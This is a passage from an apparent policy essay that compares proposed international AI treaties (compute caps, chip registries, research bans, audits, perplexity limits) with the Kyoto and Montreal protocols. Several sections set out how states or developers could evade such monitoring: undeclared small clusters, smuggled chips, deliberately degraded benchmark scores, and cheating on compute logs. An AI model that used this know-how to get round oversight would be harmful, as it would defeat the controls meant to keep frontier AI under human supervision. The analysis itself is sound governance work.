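| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
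| Under 10²² | No report or approval needed |

For the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Further training of existing models would have a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations. The technical body could exempt things like medical software and self-driving cars.

The draft's limits are strict, and would require a larger reduction than Kyoto's 5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers could keep running these models, since the draft aims to stop new and more capable models rather than withdraw old ones.

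Articles V and VI cover the chips and use Nvidia's H100 as the unit of measurement. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to keep them in a facility that the government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, and would update the register every 90 days.

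Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, while the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. They concede that China is building its own supply chain.

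### A limit that loosens every year

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Kyoto's limits did not have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide did as much damage in 2012 as in 1990. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. That is a historical average, and the current decline may well be faster because developers now use AI for some of this research.

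Suppose a treaty banned training above 10²⁴ operations and training efficiency kept improving threefold a year. After one year, a developer training at the limit could build a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. After three years, the developer could still comply with the treaty while building a model that would have taken 27 × 10²⁴ operations at the start.

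To hold capability steady, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, to about 3.7 × 10²² operations after three years and to 10²² after a little more than four. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. Anyone with half a million dollars could by then train a model that was illegal to train when the treaty began, on a cluster too small for the register. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they could do so after two years.

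Article VIII is meant to prevent this by restricting the research itself. It covers research on better training methods, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Kyoto had no such provision, and a climate treaty has reason to encourage research, because better technology makes emissions easier to cut.

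Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, tracking of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think only some hundreds are critical to frontier development. It might be possible to track that many people, but a few can be enough for a breakthrough. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight authors. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

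The research ban is the weakest part of the draft, but it is hard to remove because without it the compute limit would gain a few years at most.

### Audits instead of a ban

An inaccurate compute threshold does less harm if crossing it leads to an audit, because compute is then only a first filter for finding models worth examining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any developer that trained a model above a certain amount of compute would have to submit to audits of the model, its security against theft and the developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

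Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed proposals made since 2023, which differ widely in where they set a threshold. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

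The lowest of these figures comes from a 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wanted a global cap at 10²¹ operations and a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Sixteen H100s would perform that many operations in less than a day. An annual revision might be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think a threshold could need revising "every couple of months".

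Audits are limited because auditors don't yet know how to establish that a model is safe. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Tests can still provide some evidence. Scholefield and colleagues report that a researcher named Righetti argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it cannot perform the dangerous task, but that a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

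So an audit treaty's effect depends heavily on whether a model must be proven dangerous or proven safe. Righetti would design tests that could persuade politicians a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Because the tests are immature, most models would be allowed under the first rule and stopped under the second. An audit treaty with the second rule would therefore be closer to MIRI's ban than the word "audit" suggests.

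### Limiting capability instead of compute

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wants developers to agree on a limit that better training methods would not weaken. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by how well each one predicts text. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about that token, so a lower score means better predictions. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

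OpenAI published its own scores with the essay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, to under 0.8 for its newest. (These must be logarithms, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1.) Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.7 and 0.68, though he does not know which capabilities (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit and no starting date.

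Such a limit is attractive because it treats a model that scores 0.7 the same however little compute it took to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who considers the score a better measure than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also watch the score fall during training, so they could stop before reaching the limit.

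Comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, a score of 1.0 for the first becomes 0.77 for the second. Measuring per word or per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly said that an adjustment would be easy.

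Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, raised more serious objections. A developer could probably worsen a model's score deliberately with little effect on the abilities it cares about. The limit would also apply only to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and developers add important skills afterwards. Developers would also keep improving their methods under the limit, so progress could jump when the limit ended or someone stole those methods. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

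Pachocki addressed his proposal to companies, and it would need many more procedures and institutions to work between states. A foreign inspector would first have to know that a model existed, then run the finished model on text its developer had never seen. Inspectors checking a compute limit could start with a list of chips.

### Counting chips and seeing what they do

Fuel accounts work as a measure of emissions because almost all the carbon in fuel ends up in the air. Counting a state's chips reveals much less about whether it is complying, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next.

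The closest thing to an emissions inventory for AI is a regular report on how a company uses its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies divide their compute into categories such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used. In the paper's example, research that makes AI more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute before a limit and 20 per cent after it.

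Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of this scheme would not withstand determined cheating. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a cap of 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent. They estimate, very roughly, that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not expect that year to be enough without a more durable agreement. Lifland points out the larger gap, that a company can always do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

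MIRI's draft would put inspectors inside the data centres. Article VII provides for cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of some declared jobs to see whether they give the declared result. Operators might also have to slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Chips that report on their own use would make inspection less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough to resist a state are two to five years away.

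Even perfect detection of training might no longer be enough. The draft assumes that running existing models cannot do much to advance superintelligence, as its authors believed in August 2025. A year later, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing "automated AI development". If AI systems now do much of AI research, inspectors also have to judge what a permitted model is working on.

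Undeclared data centres are a separate problem, which gets harder as they get smaller. The figures below come from the draft, except for power, which is based on the 700 watts that one H100 draws.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power drawn by the chips | Value of satellite images | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | High | Day 1 |
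| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.7 megawatts | Some | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kilowatts | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | None | Year 2 |

Large sites are easy to find but can exceed the limit within hours, so inspectors have to watch them continuously. Kyoto's reviewers could take years because states emit gradually. Small sites need months or years to reach the limit, but the draft relies on sales records, informers and police work to find them. Its timetable also allows two years to register the smallest clusters, although Article V requires them all to be registered within 120 days.

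Chips are already missing from the records. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the number is near the top of that range, China could declare nine-tenths of its smuggled chips and still have about 100,000 undeclared, enough for the first row of the table.

Article X of the draft lets a party that suspects a hidden site ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. With only two members, that rule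 would let either state force an inspection of the other's most sensitive sites, which neither is likely to accept. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence services, which would have worked on the problem without a treaty.

### The air as a witness

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a check that no government controlled. They had agreed to end nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Scientists at the American government's atmospheric agency kept measuring its concentration in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that after 2012 the concentration had fallen only half as fast as before. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but they could not easily account for the change. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen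 by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. Their data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also in *Nature*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide rise, and there were too few stations to locate the rest. By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using the gas. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

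Scientists could detect the breach from a mountain in Hawaii, without China's permission, because gas released by a factory spreads through the atmosphere. They could not identify the factories that way, and they took about six years to notice the rise and publish it. That delay was tolerable for protecting the ozone layer, but a state in an AI race might not accept one that long.

AI training releases nothing that mixes through the atmosphere in this way, but at large scale it does leave traces outside a government's full control. The most promising is electricity use. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and heat. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case a government has secretly filled one with chips. Power use doesn't help inspectors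 at a declared data centre, where they already expect high consumption and need to find out what the chips are computing. The signal also weakens as training becomes more efficient, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 stays just as detectable.

The chip supply chain provides a second source of evidence, because the companies that make the chipmaking machines, memory and processors are in different countries and keep separate records. These records are more like the customs records behind the fuel accounts than measurements of the atmosphere. They would probably reveal a state's attempt to build a large secret stock from new chips, but efforts to track older chips through the supply chain have already failed.

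Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and researchers, some of whom may fear what they are building. Under Article X, they could report to the technical body in confidence, their employers could not hold them to secrecy agreements, and other parties would offer them and their families asylum. This would probably work better in the United States than in China, where informers run greater risks. A Chinese government might reasonably respond that American satellites and chips make China the more exposed side in every other respect. Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence about research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers, such as work on better training algorithms, because it gives off no detectable heat.

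## Developing states that are exempt or do not join

Inspectors can only check states that have accepted a limit, and the Kyoto Protocol set no limits for states with about four-fifths of the world's people. The exemption of these states became the main public argument in the United States against ratifying the protocol.

### Why Kyoto exempted most of the world

The exemption rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in Article 3 of the 1992 climate convention. Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the climate, but each state's obligations depend on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can afford, so developed states should take the lead. An annex to the convention listed the industrialised and formerly communist states, and all other states counted as developing.

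At the first conference of the convention's parties, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed that the existing duties of rich states were too weak and opened talks on stronger ones. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing states. The exemption was therefore part of the negotiators' instructions more than two years before they met in Kyoto.

The fairness argument for exempting developing states starts with past emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so today's warming depends on all that states have emitted since they industrialised. By 1990 the United States had produced nearly a third of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, and China about a twentieth. The average American emitted about 20 tonnes that year, the average Chinese person about 2 and the average Indian less than 1. Holding every state to its 1990 level would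 have made those gaps permanent. The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), argued that it would be unjust to ask poor people to give up emissions they need for a decent life so that rich people could keep emitting for comfort.

Even if one accepts all of this history, one can still argue that the exemption made the treaty less effective. Emissions were growing fastest in the exempt states, which were also about to build most of the world's new power stations. A coal plant runs for decades, so leaving these states without limits in the 1990s would raise emissions well into the next century. Building a clean plant is also cheaper than replacing a dirty one early, so the exemption left many of the cheapest emissions cuts outside the treaty.

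The arguments from fairness and effectiveness are compatible, because fairness concerns who should pay and effectiveness concerns where emissions have to fall. A treaty could satisfy both by limiting emissions in poor states and charging rich states for the cost, as the Montreal Protocol roughly did for CFCs.

Kyoto's list of states with targets also became outdated. Singapore, Kuwait and Qatar had no targets, although they were richer per head than several states that had them, and no rule moved a state from one group to the other without its consent. An AI treaty that sorted states by a list would have this problem sooner, because states' positions in AI change faster than their national incomes.

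### The American refusal and China's growth

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments adopted the protocol, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited developed states' emissions unless the agreement also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing states over the same period. It also advised him not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

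The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but no senator had voted against it, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Berlin Mandate forbade what the senators demanded, so no text could satisfy both. President Clinton's government signed Kyoto in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, objecting that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the US economy.

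China's emissions then grew far more than most people had expected. China emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990, half as much as the United States. It overtook the United States around 2006 and emitted nearly 10 billion tonnes in 2012, the last year of Kyoto's first round. It accounted for about 60 per cent of the world's increase between 1990 and 2012. By 2023 it was emitting almost 12 billion tonnes a year, nearly a third of the world's total.

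These figures support the senators' point about effectiveness, but they do not show that a target would have prevented the growth. China would have accepted only a generous target, which might have left it with surplus emission allowances, as Russia's did. The fairness argument weakened as China grew but did not disappear. By 2012 the average person in China emitted about as much as the average European, but still less than half as much as the average American.

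Limits for China were probably necessary for American support of Kyoto, but it is doubtful that they would have been sufficient. The resolution's second condition gave senators another reason to refuse, and Sunstein explains the American decision more by costs than by fairness. The Paris Agreement requires every party, including China, to set a target, and the United States has still left it twice.

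### Industry that moves to exempt states

Exempting some states can also weaken the limits on the others through leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where it is not restricted. If a German steelmaker has to pay for its emissions and a Chinese one does not, some customers will switch to Chinese steel, and the emissions from making it will occur in China instead. Before Kyoto took effect, most economic models predicted that increases elsewhere would offset between 5 and 40 per cent of the cuts. One model predicted 130 per cent, meaning that the protocol would have raised the world's emissions.

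Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for leakage in actual trade. For 40 countries and 12 industries between 1995 and 2007, they estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in producing each traded good, including earlier stages such as generating the electricity. A state with a Kyoto target imported about 8 per cent more carbon from states without one than it would have without the target, and its imports were about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five industries, among them metals, paper, and the group that includes cement and glass. They found no sign of it in textiles or wood products.

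The share of Kyoto's benefit that extra imports cancelled depends on how much the treaty cut emissions at home. In a column for VoxEU, Aichele and Felbermayr calculated that the imports offset about 40 per cent of the cut if Kyoto lowered a state's emissions by 2.85 per cent, their middle estimate. The share was about 12 per cent if Kyoto lowered emissions by 9 per cent, the highest plausible figure. In their later paper on carbon footprints, they found that imports offset the whole of the domestic cut and that imported emissions had risen by 17 percentage points relative to domestic ones. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before most states ratified Kyoto, makes these estimates harder to trust because it increased Chinese exports independently of the treaty.

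Even in the most pessimistic of these findings, the treaty achieved nothing rather than making the climate worse. Leakage in AI could do more harm, because moving a forbidden training run abroad would move the whole danger with it, possibly to a country whose government is less able to supervise it. However, far fewer countries could host frontier training than a cement works, which can go almost anywhere, because training needs large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity.

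### Paying factories to destroy a gas

Kyoto offered developing states money instead of limiting their emissions. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a government or company in a state with a target could pay for a project that cut emissions in a developing state and count the cut as its own. A project earned one credit for each tonne of emissions it prevented, measured against an estimate of what would have happened without the payment. The designers expected the money to fund clean power stations.

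Most of it went elsewhere. In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, Wara (2006) examined the roughly 700 projects then under way and found that eleven chemical plants accounted for 37 per cent of the credits expected by 2012, while all the renewable energy projects together accounted for 18 per cent. The plants made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making it produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas. Plants in developing states released this gas into the air, although burning it is cheap and most producers in rich states already burned it voluntarily.

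Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that made one kilogram of refrigerant produced about 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Wara compared the sums for that kilogram:

| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 | Euros |
|---|---|
| Price of the refrigerant | 1.60 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | 0.09 |
| Value of the credits at €9 a tonne | 3.16 |

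The credits for destroying the waste were worth 35 times what the destruction cost and about twice as much as the refrigerant. A plant could therefore profit by making refrigerant that nobody wanted and destroying the waste.

The scheme's managers saw the risk, so they admitted only existing plants and capped the waste they would credit at 3 per cent of a plant's output. The 11 plants then reported an average of 2.99 per cent, while the chemical company DuPont had cut the rate at its American plant to 1.3 per cent. The plants had also expanded faster than analysts expected in the years that set their baselines, though Wara could not tell whether they did so for the credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, had better evidence. Plants sometimes reached the limit of what they could claim, and they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when it earned them no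 credits.

A false credit does more damage than a wasted subsidy because the buyer uses it to emit a real tonne. But the plants may not have raised the world's emissions overall. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 plants in China and Mexico and found that the excess credits and the uncredited cuts nearly balanced. The baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, so plants that kept expanding destroyed more gas than they could claim credits for. This result depends on an estimate of how fast the plants would have grown without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

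Even if Munnings and colleagues are right, the scheme was a bad bargain. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 in developing states would cost about $31 million a year, and expected buyers to pay between €250 million and €750 million a year for destroying two-thirds of it. The Chinese government took 65 per cent of its plants' credit revenue in tax. NRDC, an American environmental group, adds in *The Curious Case of HFC-23* that the payments made HCFC-22 cheaper, which discouraged its users from switching to alternatives. The scheme was therefore subsidising a chemical that another treaty was phasing out because it damages the ozone layer.

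The payments were hard to stop because the sellers had learned that they could charge for restraint. The European Union banned companies in its emissions market from using these credits after April 2013. According to Climate Control News, an official of the Chinese fund that handled the revenue warned that the plants would stop burning the gas if the trade in credits ended. Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that emissions of the gas in 2018 were the highest on record, although China and India had promised to end nearly all of them.

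### How the Montreal Protocol paid

The Montreal Protocol gave developing states later deadlines. A developing state had ten extra years to meet its limits if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. A state that used more lost the extra time, however poor it was. Rich states had to stop making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing states with the extra time had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

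China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, to which rich states contribute, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra money a company has to spend to comply. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to work without CFCs, the fund pays for the equipment, not for each tonne of CFC the factory avoids. Seven developed and seven developing states sit on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

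The parties set aside up to $240 million for the fund's first three years. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production by 2010, in instalments that depended on audits. In 2013 it promised China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs, including HCFC-22, except for use as a raw material. By 2023 the fund had received $5.1 billion, or about $160 million a year, which is less than Wara's lowest estimate of what rich states would spend each year on HFC-23 alone.

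Developing states ended nearly all of their reported CFC production and use on the Montreal Protocol's schedule. Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China shows that paying developing states did not guarantee compliance. But China had by then accepted a limit, so other parties could call the production a breach and press the government to stop it. They could not accuse a Kyoto-exempt state of a breach for emitting more, because Kyoto set no limit on its emissions.

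The Montreal Protocol's fund could add up the costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals because they came from a fairly small number of factories and had affordable substitutes. A state's losses from forgoing frontier AI, by contrast, are unknown and possibly enormous. A fund for an AI treaty could pay for inspectors, secure data centres and safety testing, but no fund could compensate a major power for the advantages it expected from AI.

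### Three groups of states in AI

The states Kyoto calls "developing" have very different positions in AI and would ask for different things in return for joining a treaty. Their demands are partly guesswork, since none of them has stated its terms.

| Group | What it could do outside a treaty | What it would probably want for joining |
|---|---|---|
| China | Build frontier AI itself | Equal limits on the United States, equal authority, access to chips |
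| Possible hosts, such as India and the Gulf monarchies | House other states' training runs | Chips, investment, access to the best permitted models |
| Most other states | Very little at the frontier | Protection, compensation, access and a say in the rules |

China had no Kyoto target, but an AI treaty that exempted it would leave out one of the two states that matter most. The US Senate would almost certainly reject such a treaty, and this time it would have an overwhelming argument that the treaty would not work. China could accept limits without giving up its status as a developing country. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop seeking the special treatment that developing countries can claim in new World Trade Organization talks, while still describing itself as one. Money would not persuade China to restrain its AI developers, but proof that American developers had stopped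 might. Looser American controls on chip exports might also persuade it, although they would give it more chips to cheat with.

The states that might host training have no frontier developers of their own but could offer electricity, land or capital. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Even if half of that power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about 3.5 million H100 chips, far more than a forbidden training run would need. If the United States and China limited training at home but left such states out of the agreement, they would be the obvious destinations for leakage.

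The bargaining power of exempt and non-member states depends on chips they do not make. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that no middle power will match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them could keep some technological independence. Suppliers could withhold chips to keep a state from becoming a haven for dangerous AI development, so these states may accept inspection in return for secure supplies. India would be harder to satisfy than the Gulf states. It has the engineers and the domestic market to hope for a frontier developer of its own, and it has long rejected treaties that give other states privileges it lacks.

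Most states belong to the third group. Unlike emissions limits, a ceiling on frontier training would take nothing away from them today, because none of their developers is near it. Fairness therefore does not require exempting them, but it does require the states that create the danger to pay for controlling it. Signatures from this group would add little restraint by themselves, but they would leave fewer places to hide a data centre and make the limits look less like a private arrangement between two powers.

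### What small states asked for in Barbados

The third group formally stated its demands on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown. At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never before taken part in talks on AI with other governments, allAfrica (2026) reported.

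In answer to an interviewer's questions, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency, and that the switch should be a condition of sale. A switch would protect Barbados from a service it had bought and could no longer trust, but it would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from servers in another country. For that, Barbados would need the developer's government to act, or at least a way to claim compensation.

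The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants wanted regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

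Guterres, who used the summit to call for a global framework for managing AI risks, has also proposed a fund for AI capacity. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions a UN-supported network of 27 training and research centres in five regions. Building this capacity is partly meant to improve safety. allAfrica reports that AI models perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them, so a test in English may miss failures that matter to users in Bridgetown or Lagos. Some campaigners want more than a share of other countries' technology. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South itself.

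At the Bridgetown meeting on safety, the most concrete requests were for more computing power and skills. That makes sense for states with no frontier development to restrain, but it means the third group's support for a treaty may depend on what it receives. A regional pool of computing power would also have to fit within the treaty's limits. Even 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft within two weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor a pool of that size like any other. Several governments would share the pool's records, so a training run should be harder to hide there than in a national data centre.

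### Trading access for restraint

Several proposals would turn these requests into a bargain in which states that accept limits get a share of what AI produces. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things leading states could share: resources such as chips, access to AI systems, and profits. Scholefield and colleagues list such sharing as one way to get states with less advanced AI to join a treaty. They also cite a suggestion that sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

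States can divert shared resources to dangerous uses, as happened with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Before the treaty, Canada had supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use. India never joined the treaty, and it used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Chips are just as easy to divert. Access to a model that runs on the supplier's servers is safer, because the supplier can see how customers use it and withdraw it from a state that breaks an AI treaty. Sharing profits gives away no capability, but companies or their governments have to give up money.

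Paying states directly for restraint could repeat the HFC-23 problem. If a fund paid states $10,000 a year for every H100 they kept out of frontier training, a chip that costs about $31,000 would pay for itself in just over three years, and its owner could earn more by using it for permitted work. States that had never planned a frontier model would buy chips to qualify, so the fund would increase the number of states able to build one. Inspectors could weigh the gas at the HFC-23 plants, but nobody can measure a model that a state says it would otherwise have trained.

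The managers of the Clean Development Mechanism tried to solve this by crediting only plants that already existed. But refrigerant plants could still raise their output late in the period used to set their baselines, so a similar rule for AI would have to count chips as of a date before anyone expected payments. Even then, the rule would reward the states that had come closest to dangerous development and give nothing to those that had stayed away from it.

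Montreal's rule is safer because auditors can check the costs a state claims, so the state gains little by inflating them. An AI fund on that model would pay for registering chips, hosting inspectors and testing models, and give every compliant party access to permitted AI on the same terms. A state could not get more by threatening to build something dangerous. But the fund would also give nothing extra to a state with a real frontier programme to abandon, so it would suit the third group far better than China.

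### The complaint that limits would freeze the ranking

States that are behind in AI could object that a limit would keep them behind. Under MIRI's draft, developers could go on using the models they already have, and most of the strongest belong to American companies. An Indian developer could not train a model with as much compute as American companies were using by 2023. India raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that AI is already developing within unequal structures, and that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who benefits from it. A treaty written by those two states would invite suspicion that it protected their position.

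The objection depends on the assumption that the states behind would otherwise catch up. Most of them are unlikely to, because training a frontier model takes more money and chips each year, and the leading companies now use AI to speed up their own research. Without a limit, the gap between Barbados and the United States would probably grow. China is the exception because it is only months behind and might overtake the United States. A freeze would deny it a real chance of leading, though it would also keep the United States from pulling further ahead.

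A fixed compute limit on its own would help states that are behind, because their developers could keep improving through better training methods while the leaders could not use their larger stock of chips to stay ahead. But better training methods would soon make the limit too weak to protect anyone. Measures that keep the limit effective, such as MIRI's restrictions on research, would also keep states in their current order.

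The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar complaint with a grace period that let developing states keep using CFCs while rich states stopped. A few more years of CFC use did limited harm, but a single frontier AI system of the kind a treaty would ban could cause a catastrophe. A grace period would let latecomers build such systems, so negotiators would have to offer them something else.

Equal access to the permitted models is the most plausible substitute, and it would give most states better AI than they could build themselves. It would also make them dependent on the supplier. Mottley wants the buyer to be able to switch a model off, but the supplier can switch it off too, and a government that relied on American or Chinese AI for its hospitals and tax office would find it hard to defy the country that supplied it. Publishing the weights of the permitted models would end that dependence,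 but it would also let anyone remove the models' safeguards.

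## Penalties for staying out and rules for leaving

Some states will not join a treaty just to get access to permitted AI models, and a state that joins may later want to leave. Kyoto had a penalty for states that missed their targets, but the penalty was nearly ineffective because the treaty had almost nothing to deter states from staying out or leaving.

### Kyoto's penalty

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) required a state that exceeded its limit to make up each excess tonne with 1.3 tonnes in the next period. The state also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could not sell allowances until the compliance committee restored its right to do so. For example, a state that had 460 million allowances for 2008 to 2012 and emitted 480 million tonnes could still buy the missing 20 million allowances until 100 days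 after the final expert review. If it did not, it would lose 26 million allowances from its next allocation. The extra 30 per cent is equivalent to interest of a little over 5 per cent a year for five years.

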